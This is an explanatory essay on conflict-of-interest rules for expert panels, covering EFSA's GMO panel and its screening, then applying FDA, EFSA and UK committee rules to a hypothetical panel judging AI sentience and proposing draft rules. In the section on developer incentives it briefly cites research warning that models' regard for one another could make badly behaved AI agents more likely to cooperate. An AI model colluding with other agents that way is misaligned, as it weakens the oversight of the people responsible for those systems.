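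A percentage makes some sense as a measure of dependence, since a large laboratory can more easily do without €90,000 than a small one. But it also lets a laboratory with €4 million for the same research take €1 million from the seed company. And because the calculation ignores research on other subjects, a company could pay for most of a laboratory's work without exceeding the limit.

The screening table also doesn't restrict the professor when the agenda overlaps with her funding. Read literally, it would let her help assess the seed company's product. EFSA's general definition of a conflict includes ties that people could reasonably see as compromising an expert's independence, so staff would have grounds to exclude her from that discussion. It would be safer for the table to state this exclusion.

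According to *EFSA*, an article by the French GMO-monitoring group Inf'OGM, a former member of the GMO panel declared one project partly funded by the seed company Limagrain and another that received money from its competitor Corteva. He stated that private money made up no more than 25 percent of his research budget. The European Parliament has proposed abolishing the 25 percent threshold, a change that would have kept him off the panel.

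### How EFSA checks and publishes declarations

Experts declare their current interests and those of the past five years, and must update their declarations within 45 days of any change. The scientific unit that works with the panel assesses each declaration. EFSA's lawyers then check the assessment, which gives some protection against a unit that is too eager to keep a useful expert.

EFSA checks a random sample of declarations twice a year. Economisti Associati found that staff compared documents such as the declaration and the expert's CV but did not consult outside sources. The checks found only six serious omissions from 2018 through 2022. The experts may have been honest, but the checks could also have missed omissions, because someone who left a consulting job off the declaration could easily leave it off the CV as well.

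The 2025 rules let EFSA ask for an expert's tax return and hire a contractor to do the checks. A tax return could reveal a consulting fee, but usually not a grant that a company paid to the expert's university. Searching company websites and the acknowledgments in scientific papers would be an inexpensive way to find some of the ties that tax returns don't show.

If an expert hides an interest that would have counted as a conflict, EFSA can reprimand them, suspend them for six months to a year, or dismiss them and ban them from its work for up to ten years. After a suspension or dismissal, EFSA must also review the opinions the expert worked on. This rule is useful because removing a biased member does not correct advice the panel has already given.

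EFSA reports on its screening every year, most recently in an annex to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). Three law professors examined the figures for 2018 through 2022 in a study for the Parliament. According to Inf'OGM's summary of the study, EFSA identified 94 conflicts in those five years, of which 36 concerned animal health and welfare, 28 concerned pesticides and five concerned GMOs. The agency cut back some of its independence work during the COVID-19 pandemic, so these numbers may be too low.

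EFSA granted waivers in more than half of these cases, a higher share than on the FDA's drug committees. The criteria for granting waivers were unclear, according to the Parliament's study. But in 2022, waivers amounted to only about 0.2 percent of the number of declarations EFSA screened. The rules probably have most of their effect by discouraging people with obvious conflicts from applying.

EFSA also publishes a register of the jobs its board members take in the two years after they leave. Diána Bánáti would now have to tell the agency about her move to ILSI, but the rules still don't let EFSA forbid it.

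### Whether conflicts became less common after 2013

Just before the board adopted the 2017 policy, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Recruitment Errors* (2017) reported that 46 percent of the 211 experts on EFSA's ten panels had a financial conflict of interest, down from 59 percent in 2013. (The group's original 2013 report gave 58 percent.) It used two definitions:

- A direct conflict meant that a regulated company had paid the expert or the expert's research team in the past five years, or that the expert had owned shares in one.
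- An indirect conflict meant that the expert had a position in an organization that got more than 20 percent of its funding from regulated companies.

The group found direct conflicts among 26.5 percent of the experts and indirect ones among 30.3 percent. It first reported that more than 16 percent had both, then corrected this to 10.9 percent. The corrected figure is consistent with the 45.9 percent who had any conflict (26.5 + 30.3 − 10.9). About 19 percent of the experts, or two fifths of those with conflicts, had only an indirect one, and some of them may never have received money from a company themselves.

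The comparison with 2013 suggests a real fall but is not good enough to measure it precisely. Both counts used experts' own declarations and included ties to any company EFSA regulates. The group called its methods "comparable" but described the 2017 assessment as simpler. It found more cases in 2017 that it could not classify, and acknowledged that experts might be leaving out more of their interests. Either problem would make the 2017 figure look lower. The share fell on every panel except plant health, so a few unusual appointments are less likely to explain the change.

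Experts' ties seem to have had little effect on whom EFSA reappointed. Reappointed experts made up 52 percent of the 2017 panels, and 59 percent of them had conflicts of interest in 2013, the same share as among all experts that year. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that independence did not seem to have been a criterion. A simpler explanation is that EFSA applied its own narrower definition of a conflict of interest, under which most of these ties did not count.

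EFSA had likewise objected that the 2013 count ignored whether a tie related to the expert's own panel. Chemistry World's *European Food Safety Agency rebuffs accusations of loopholes in rules governing conflicts* reported that Martin Pigeon, one of the campaigners, could not name an EFSA assessment that experts with such ties had influenced. This weakens claims that the ties had corrupted EFSA's advice. But influence is hard to prove when a whole panel has agreed on an opinion, and conflict rules are meant to prevent such influence without waiting for proof.

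Some examples in the 2017 report are hard to dismiss even under EFSA's approach. The vice-chair of the pesticides panel, for instance, was receiving research funding from the pesticide industry's European lobby group. The panel's subject clearly matched the funder's interests, so only the 25 percent threshold could make the funding acceptable.

EFSA has a practical reason not to tighten its rules much further. In 2017 it estimated that it would lose about twice as much expertise with a five-year cooling-off period as with a two-year one. An EU agency can work with a five-year period, as the European Chemicals Agency does, though it may have a larger pool of experts to choose from than EFSA. In a 2025 survey about EFSA's work on biological hazards, respondents named the shrinking pool of unbiased experts as one of the agency's main challenges (Whitworth, 2025, *EFSA's biological hazards work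 backed in survey*).

### The 2024 GMO panel

The GMO panel assesses genetically modified plants and other organisms before the EU decides whether to allow them, and helps write the guidelines for these assessments. Its current members took office in July 2024 and serve until June 2029. EFSA handled the candidates' declarations of interest from July to December 2023 (EFSA, 2024), so it selected them under the 2017 policy.

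The panel was the first choice of 104 applicants. EFSA found 91 of them eligible and judged 59 sufficiently qualified, according to the minutes of its *17th GMO Network meeting* (2024). It dropped one candidate because of a conflict of interest. One appointee then withdrew, which left 16 members.

That September, Testbiotech's *Conflicts of interest taint the independence of EFSA* (2024) reported, based on the members' declarations and other sources, that almost half of the 16 were involved in developing genetically engineered plants and that some had worked with companies such as Syngenta and Corteva. The group also found that five had applied for patents on such plants, often with companies, and that the chair advised industry on EFSA's risk assessments. It reported that many members belonged to organizations that were lobbying the EU to loosen its rules on plants made with newer techniques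 such as gene editing. *Conflict of interest within the European Food Safety Authority*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Bursa, reports that six members are or have been involved in lobbying.

EFSA does not appear to have published a reply to these findings. But according to its minutes (EFSA, 2024), it had screened the members' declarations before the panel's first meeting in July 2024 and found no conflicts related to the agenda. It reached the same conclusion before a meeting in mid-2026.

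EFSA's rules explain much of this difference. Developing plants at a university or public institute counts as work in the public interest. Research with a company is acceptable if private money stays within the 25 percent limit. Members with patents can serve if they leave when the panel discusses anything related to their patents. EFSA assesses memberships in scientific or lobbying organizations case by case.

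The claim about the chair is more serious. Under the rules, advice to companies counts as consultancy even if it is unpaid, and consultancy on the panel's subject disqualifies an expert from serving as a member or chair. If the chair was privately advising companies on how EFSA assesses GMOs, it is hard to see how the appointment complied with them. But Testbiotech does not say in its summary what the advice involved. Explaining EFSA's requirements at a public workshop, as part of a job at a public institute, would be much less troubling. EFSA could settle the matter by publishing its reasons for clearing the chair.

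### Whether working in a field is a conflict of interest

EFSA argues in its policy that people are experts because of their interests, experience and activities. Testbiotech partly agrees, accepting that knowing how to develop genetically modified plants is relevant to judging their risks. A scientist who has edited plant genes is probably better than most at spotting an unintended change in the DNA.

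Developers do have a stake in safety requirements, though, because looser ones would make their research easier to turn into products and stricter ones might make years of work commercially worthless. An ecologist who studies the risks of modified plants may have the opposite incentive, because her research would attract less funding if regulators stopped worrying about those risks. Almost everyone in a field has some professional interest in how important others think their work is.

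It therefore seems better to address a shared profession by balancing the panel, and to exclude people only for more specific stakes, such as a patent, a fee or a product under review. Corporate Europe Observatory took a similar view in 2017. It left intellectual conflicts out of its count because it thought panels should exclude people for financial conflicts but manage intellectual ones through openness and a range of opinions.

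By that standard, Testbiotech's best argument concerns the panel as a whole. It complained that EFSA had never filled the GMO panel so one-sidedly with developers, and that this left less room for experts in ecology. EFSA has no rule against such an imbalance, since it chooses members to cover the necessary disciplines, not to represent different views. It had 59 qualified candidates, more than three for each seat, so it could perhaps have appointed fewer developers without lowering its standards, depending on how many of the others were ecologists or had similar expertise.

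Balance matters most when the panel writes guidelines. A member with a patent on one plant can leave while colleagues assess that plant, but guidelines on gene editing could affect the value of every patent in the field. The rules don't make clear whether all five members with patent applications would have to leave such a discussion. Excluding them would remove almost a third of the panel, but letting them stay would mean they help write guidelines that cover their own inventions.

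The European Ombudsman does not appear to have ruled on the 2024 panel. In an earlier case, Testbiotech complained about Harry Kuiper, who chaired the GMO panel from 2003 to 2012. The Ombudsman found no conflict of interest from 2009 to 2012 but did not investigate in detail 2003 to 2005, the period Testbiotech considered most important (Testbiotech, *EU Ombudsman judgement on EFSA GMO Expert Panel 'highly unsatisfactory'*, 2013).

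In another complaint, according to the European Ombudsman, the complainant wanted EFSA to replace its working group on genetically modified insects with one whose members had no bias or conflict of interest. In 2015 the Ombudsman concluded that EFSA had failed to make sure university scientists declared all relevant information, and recommended revising the rules (GMWatch, *EFSA is unaware of the facts, or is seemingly trying to mislead*).

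Under its rules, EFSA still largely disregards what companies give a scientist's university. US law can treat a university's stake in a product as the professor's own, whereas EFSA looks mainly at money that benefits the expert's own research. Economisti Associati thought checking universities' finances would be too much work for a small risk. That is probably right for a large university with hundreds of corporate partners, but EFSA could ask only whether the university owns a patent on the product under review or a share in the company that makes it.

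## Applying the rules to a panel on AI sentience

No government appears to have set up a panel to judge whether an AI system is sentient. As of late 2026, developers assess their own systems, sometimes with help from a small nonprofit called Eleos AI Research, while academics publish competing tests. If an agency appointed a panel, the FDA's and EFSA's rules would exclude most people with inside knowledge of the system but admit people with firm opinions about it. The rules would also be harder to apply to AI than to drugs or food, because it is often unclear which answer a developer wants.

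### Who assesses AI sentience now

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a report called a system card when it releases a major model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, includes a welfare assessment. In it, the company asks how the model's experiences would be going if it had any. The company is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude is sentient and does not try to settle the question.

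Much of the evidence comes from the model's own statements. In one test, another Claude model interviewed it about 25 times on each of 41 questions, such as whether it believes it is conscious. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the model rated potentially unpleasant aspects of its situation 4.4 on average. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself, and the table of contents lists no outside assessment of welfare. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the welfare assessment of the next version, which came out in November.

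Anthropic has used outside assessors before. Eleos evaluated Claude 4 in 2025, according to NYU (2025), which hosted a discussion between Eleos and Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also included findings from Eleos. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its account of them to match the latest version of Eleos's report. When an outside assessor writes its own report, readers can compare it with the developer's summary.

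Eleos is legally independent of AI developers, but some of its staff have worked for them. Its chief scientist was an Anthropic Fellow, according to *Dillon Plunkett*, a profile from the research training program MATS. Its managing director used to work on policy at OpenAI, MATS reports. Eleos also wants to build relationships with leading developers, according to MATS's *Rosie Campbell (Eleos)*. Without a developer's cooperation, an assessor can test only what the public can, so an organization that needs access for its next assessment has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Most conflict rules would not cover this need for access, because it is not a job, a fee or a shareholding.

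Little public information is available about Eleos's funding. Impala's *Eleos AI Research Inc*, a machine-written profile and therefore a weak source, puts Eleos's 2024 revenue at $762,200, with no single funder providing half or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* page shows how much an AI research group can disclose. It lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with the donor, date and amount.

Academics disclose their ties paper by paper. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes a framework for assessing AI consciousness, notes that one author co-founded and owns shares in a company developing AI. Its acknowledgements mention European Research Council funding and state that the views are not those of Google DeepMind.

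Over 150 people have signed an open letter asking philosophy journals to require this kind of disclosure from authors with industry ties. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on the letter, supports the main request but objects to making authors disclose close personal relationships with company employees. It also argues that academics have their own reasons to be hostile to AI, since critical articles are easier to publish and chatbots have made teaching harder.

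### Proposals for independent assessment

*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. It recommends that developers assess their systems for consciousness at several stages and have independent experts audit the process. It does not call for an official panel, though Butlin and Lappas expect laws to become necessary because some companies will ignore voluntary principles.

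Butlin and Lappas have ties of their own, which the paper discloses. Conscium, a London company, paid for Butlin's work on the paper, and Lappas was affiliated with both Conscium and a university in Athens. Butlin has since joined Eleos, according to MATS's *Patrick Butlin*.

Butlin and Lappas suggest that one auditor could serve several competing companies, to keep auditors independent. This fits the evidence from FDA votes, where favorable voting was clearest among members tied to a single company. But rival drug makers usually want different products to succeed. A finding that one chatbot is sentient could create duties for every company that sells something similar, and an auditor's clients would then all hope for the same answer.

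Another option is to limit the share of an assessor's funding that comes from developers. FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, caps this at 10 percent of its annual revenue, according to *We are committed to transparency*. Governments could also pay for the tests. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes nine criteria for deciding when governments, contractors, grant-funded outsiders or the companies themselves should develop the tests.

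According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience* that precautions should be proportionate to the probability that a being is sentient. Butlin and Lappas cite the book when they suggest involving the authorities and the public in major decisions.

Together these ideas suggest that experts should estimate the probability of sentience and other people should decide what to do about it. That would reduce the pressure on a panel, because a member could put the probability at 10 percent without also voting on whether a company must change its product. Birch himself has filed declarations of interest for the UK government's Animals in Science Committee.

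### The UK's Animal Sentience Committee

The closest official body is the UK's Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether ministers have properly considered animal welfare in their policies. It is a precedent for membership rules but not for the question an AI panel would face, because the law already defines which animals count as sentient and the committee does not discuss what sentience means.

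The Animal Sentience Committee's *Terms of Reference* (2023) treat both sides of the animal welfare debate alike, requiring members to declare paid work for the farming industry, animal protection societies, research bodies or the veterinary profession. Members must also declare grants that support their unit, even if they gain nothing personally. The Committee's *Register of members' interests* (2024) is public and has no minimum value below which members can omit an interest.

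Members who declare an interest decide at each meeting, in consultation with the chair, whether to leave a discussion. The environment secretary appoints the members and can dismiss one whose conflict of interest threatens the integrity of the committee's work.

Other rules deal with opinions and earlier advice:

- Members must declare political interests, such as party office or membership of a direct-action group.
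- They may not make political statements on matters directly related to the committee's work, with an exception for elected politicians and members of the House of Lords.
- A member who advised the government on a policy through another animal welfare committee may not help scrutinize a related decision.

In August 2024 the six members included a farm owner, who chaired the committee, and a department head at the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity. EFSA would probably bar both from its panels, since it excludes people with stakes in the food industry and employees of lobby groups. Another member declared two decades of research grants from funders including egg companies and the RSPCA. One member declared a friendship with a man who had interests in a cattle tuberculosis test.

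Such a committee can draw on people who know farms and people who campaign for animals, and readers can see which members are which. The weakness is that so much depends on the chair and the minister. The chair advises colleagues on whether their interests should keep them out of a discussion, although he has a farming interest himself. The system also suits a committee that examines many policies better than a panel on one product, where a member who had to leave the discussion would have no other work to do.

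### Six candidates for one panel

Suppose a US agency wants a panel to judge whether one developer's new chatbot is sentient. Six people apply:

- An employee of the developer who runs its welfare tests.
- A consultant to whom the developer pays $20,000 a year for advice on those tests.
- A neuroscientist who owns $40,000 of stock in a publicly traded rival.
- A professor with a grant from the agency that is setting up the panel, for research on animal minds.
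- A philosopher whose book argues that no computer can be sentient.
- A university researcher whose salary comes from a grant by a charity that promotes AI welfare.

Under the FDA's rules, the employee, the consultant and the neuroscientist all have financial conflicts and would need waivers. The employee would be the hardest to approve, because the FDA's withdrawn guidance ruled out waivers for outside experts who were leading the sponsor's trial, and running the developer's tests is much the same. The other two have stakes below that guidance's $50,000 limit, so the agency might grant them waivers if it could not find anyone else.

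The professor could take part because the panel would not be discussing her grant. The philosopher could too, unless the agency had evidence that his opinion interfered with his advice. The charity is not a party to the review, so its grantee probably has at most an appearance of a conflict.

The EPA's 2017 ban on grant holders would also remove the professor, although her research is about animals.

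If EFSA's rules covered the AI industry instead of the food industry, the employee and the consultant would have to wait two years after their work ended, and the neuroscientist would have to sell her shares. The professor's public grant would not count against her. EFSA aims its 25 percent limit on research funding at industry money, so the charity's grant would probably be acceptable, but a job at a charity that lobbies would not.

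| Candidate | FDA's rules | Federal rules plus the EPA's 2017 ban | EFSA's rules | UK committee's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | Only with a waiver | Only with a waiver | No | Can serve after declaring |
| Developer's consultant | Only with a waiver | Only with a waiver | No | Can serve after declaring |
| Rival's shareholder | Only with a waiver | Only with a waiver | Not until she sells | Can serve after declaring |
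| Professor with the agency's grant | Yes | No | Yes | Can serve after declaring |
| Philosopher with a published view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can serve after declaring |
| Charity-funded researcher | Probably | Probably | Probably | Can serve after declaring |
| Eligible without a waiver | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6, if the minister agrees |

The FDA's and EFSA's rules leave the same three people on the panel, none of whom has worked on the chatbot. The philosopher has already ruled out sentience, and the charity's grantee may well lean the other way, so the professor could have the deciding vote. The EPA's ban would remove her, and the panel might then split one to one.

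The table would look the same if the philosopher's book had argued that today's chatbots *are* sentient. A majority of the panel might then hold that view before seeing any evidence, and none of the conflict rules would prevent this. In the United States, the main safeguard would be the requirement of fair balance, which courts have rarely enforced.

The wording of the question also affects who can join. If the agency asked about chatbots in general, the American exemption for industry-wide matters might let the employee join without a waiver, though the EPA's ban would still exclude the professor. But the exemption requires that a ruling affect all the companies in the same way, and the agency's lawyers could find that hard to show when only a few companies build the most advanced models.

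### Which answer would the developer want?

Unlike a drug company hoping for approval, a developer might want a panel to find its chatbot sentient, or dread it.

A finding of sentience could severely disrupt a developer's business. Butlin and Lappas argue that an organization that believes it has built a conscious system by accident should generally pause its work and not deploy the system. The finding could also lead to legal limits on how a developer trains, copies or deletes its models. Butlin and Lappas warn that a company may therefore ignore signs of consciousness, or dismiss the possibility too confidently in order to avoid disruptive attention.

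But they also describe ways a developer could profit. Promising a conscious machine may attract attention and investment. Users who think a chatbot is conscious may become more attached to it, trust it more and tell it more about themselves. A company that sells AI companions could gain a good deal from this. One that runs millions of copies of a model for office work would probably care more about the costs.

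Developers disagree in public as well. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) insisted that AI systems do not feel or suffer and criticized Anthropic for treating the question as open. He co-founded DeepMind and later joined Microsoft, which sells its own AI systems. Suggesting a commercial motive for either position would not show which one is right.

It can be hard to tell whether even a single result favors a study's funder. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how much consideration five companies' models showed for other models. Anthropic's fellowship program supported the work, and Anthropic's model generally showed the most consideration. That might flatter the company, but the researchers also warned that such consideration could make badly behaved AI agents more likely to cooperate with each other, which would be a drawback.

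The neuroscientist's shares are just as hard to interpret. If the public concluded that only the reviewed chatbot was sentient, customers might switch to the rival or find the reviewed one more appealing. If the rival's chatbot works in a similar way, any new duties would probably apply to both.

This uncertainty makes disclosure less useful. The estimators in the coin experiment corrected too little even though they knew which way their advisers leaned. People reading a sentience panel's report might not know whether to adjust its estimate up or down. Excluding people with financial ties works whichever way the ties would bias them, so the case for exclusion is stronger here than at the FDA. But researchers would find it harder to show that exclusion had helped, because they could not tell which votes favored the company's interests.

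### The developer also shapes the evidence

An AI developer can train its model to describe itself in a particular way, whereas a drug company cannot train the patients in its own trials to describe their symptoms in a particular way. Suleyman objects that Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status are not evidence of anything, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls that status uncertain. Mowshowitz similarly argued in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that one Claude model answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them.

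Anthropic acknowledges much of this problem. In 93.9 percent of cases, Mythos 5.1's interview responses included the caveat that it might be answering positively only because of its training. Anthropic doubts that this reflects advanced self-awareness, since the training data may include discussions of this point. Training can also make a model answer negatively. Butlin and Lappas give the example of a chatbot whose developer makes it insist that it could not be conscious.

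Even a panel with no conflicts of interest could reach a biased conclusion by relying on what an AI model writes about itself. To judge those statements, the panel would need to know how the developer trained the model, and the people who know are mostly the developer's employees. Strict membership rules would exclude them, so the panel would also need a rule requiring the developer to hand over its training records and make its staff available for questions.

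The developer's models may also help with the assessment. In Anthropic's tests, one Claude model interviewed another, and an AI model judged how consistent the answers were. This saves a lot of labor, but an independent panel should probably use another company's model, or human interviewers, for at least part of the work.

### No later evidence, and experts who wrote the tests

FDA advisers sometimes find out later whether they were right about a drug, for example when a long trial reveals heart attacks or doctors report deaths from a skin reaction. Nobody has a comparable way to check a judgment about AI sentience, because any later test would depend on the same disputed theories as the judgment itself.

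These theories can matter more than the evidence about a particular model. In 2023 a large team that included Butlin, Robert Long and Birch published a list of 14 indicators of consciousness, drawn from neuroscience. The team assumed that running the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, a view called computational functionalism. Other researchers, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think that consciousness may require a living body. They could agree that a chatbot had every indicator and still doubt that it was conscious.

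Suppose, purely for illustration, that functionalists on a seven-member panel put the probability of sentience at 40 percent and those who think life is necessary put it at 1 percent. The panel's average depends on who appoints it:

- With five functionalists and two others, it is (5 × 40 + 2 × 1) ÷ 7, or about 29 percent.
- With two functionalists and five others, it is (2 × 40 + 5 × 1) ÷ 7, or about 12 percent.

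An official could more than double the estimate by choosing different members, even if the evidence stayed the same and no member had a financial conflict. The FDA's peptide panel raised a similar problem, but the FDA could at least look for clinical trials to compare with the panel's view.

The field is also so small that the people who designed the tests are among those best qualified to apply them. Butlin and Long both work at Eleos, which assesses developers' models. If a panel relied mainly on the 14 indicators, EFSA's rule against reviewing one's own work could exclude the whole 2023 team that designed them, including Birch. Letting them all serve would repeat EFSA's mistake with the threshold of toxicological concern. But replacing them with people who have published rival tests would not solve the problem, because those people may have a similar stake in rejecting the indicators.

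### Draft rules for a panel

These eight rules are a starting point for an official panel. Each comes with the case behind it and the strongest objection to it.

1. **No voting member may hold shares in an AI developer, or take a salary or fees from one from two years before joining until two years after the panel reports.** The case for this comes from the FDA, both from the votes of members tied only to the sponsor and from company payments to advisers after their votes. The objection is that developers employ many of the people who know most about these systems. A researcher who left two years ago knows the inside of models that the company has long since replaced, and a young one may refuse to give up two years of possible jobs.

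2. **Developers' staff and the designers of the tests appear as witnesses without a vote, like EFSA's hearing experts.** EFSA's working group on the threshold of toxicological concern is the warning here. The rule might change less than it seems to, because members who know less about a test may simply defer to the witness who designed it.

3. **A government research grant does not exclude anyone unless the panel is reviewing the work it pays for.** The EPA's 2017 ban removed academics without showing that their grants had biased their advice. The risk is greater in a new field, where one public program might pay for most of the independent research. Its grantees would have reason to avoid a firm "no", since that could end interest in the subject and the funding with it.

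4. **Published opinions do not exclude anyone, but the panel must include people who disagree about whether a computer could ever be sentient.** Members list the positions they have taken in the past five years. Under this rule, the EPA would have kept Deborah Rice's comments and looked for a reviewer who disagreed with her. The hard part is deciding how many seats each view deserves. Equal numbers could make an unpopular theory look as well supported as a popular one, and proportional numbers could leave its critics with no influence.

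5. **Members declare ties to developers, AI-welfare charities and campaigns against AI rights on the same public form, with the amounts.** Staff check the forms against public records. This follows the Animal Sentience Committee's equal treatment of farming and animal charities, and it would catch ties like those of the FDA's patient representatives to groups that drug companies fund. The debate about AI rights is heated, however, and some good candidates might stay away to avoid public attacks over a small grant.

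6. **No member may come from an organization that gets more than 10 percent of its revenue from developers.** FAR.AI already follows such a limit, and the ILSI affair at EFSA shows why a panel might need one. The limit is crude. On its 2024 revenue, Eleos could have taken about $76,000 from developers, while an organization with $20 million could take $2 million. It also ignores free access to models, which may be worth more to an assessor than money.

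7. **A scientific academy nominates the members, who serve staggered terms and can lose their seats only for misconduct, absence or an undisclosed conflict.** The peptide panel and the EPA's mass dismissals show what officials can do without such limits. An academy may have a favorite theory of its own, though, and protected terms would make its choices hard to undo.

8. **Each member publishes a probability of sentience, with reasons.** Journalists could recalculate the 2005 painkiller votes because they knew how each member had voted. Publishing the estimates next to the members' declarations would show whether people with certain ties or theories gave higher or lower answers, even if nobody could tell who was right. Critics could fairly reply that a figure such as 15 percent looks far more precise than the science behind it.

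*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious and that making them legal persons would be disastrous. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI policy. Under the rules on opinions and declarations, Hoel and Aguirre could both serve if they met the financial rules, but they would have to declare their paper and any campaign ties. The academy would also have to nominate people who think that today's systems might be sentient.

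Of the six candidates, the professor, the philosopher and the charity-funded researcher could vote, and the neuroscientist could join them once she had sold her stock. The employee and the consultant would testify. If developers provided much of the charity's money, its researcher might still qualify, because the 10 percent limit applies to her university. The panel would have to rely on her declaration to learn who funded the charity, so the form should also ask who funds each funder.
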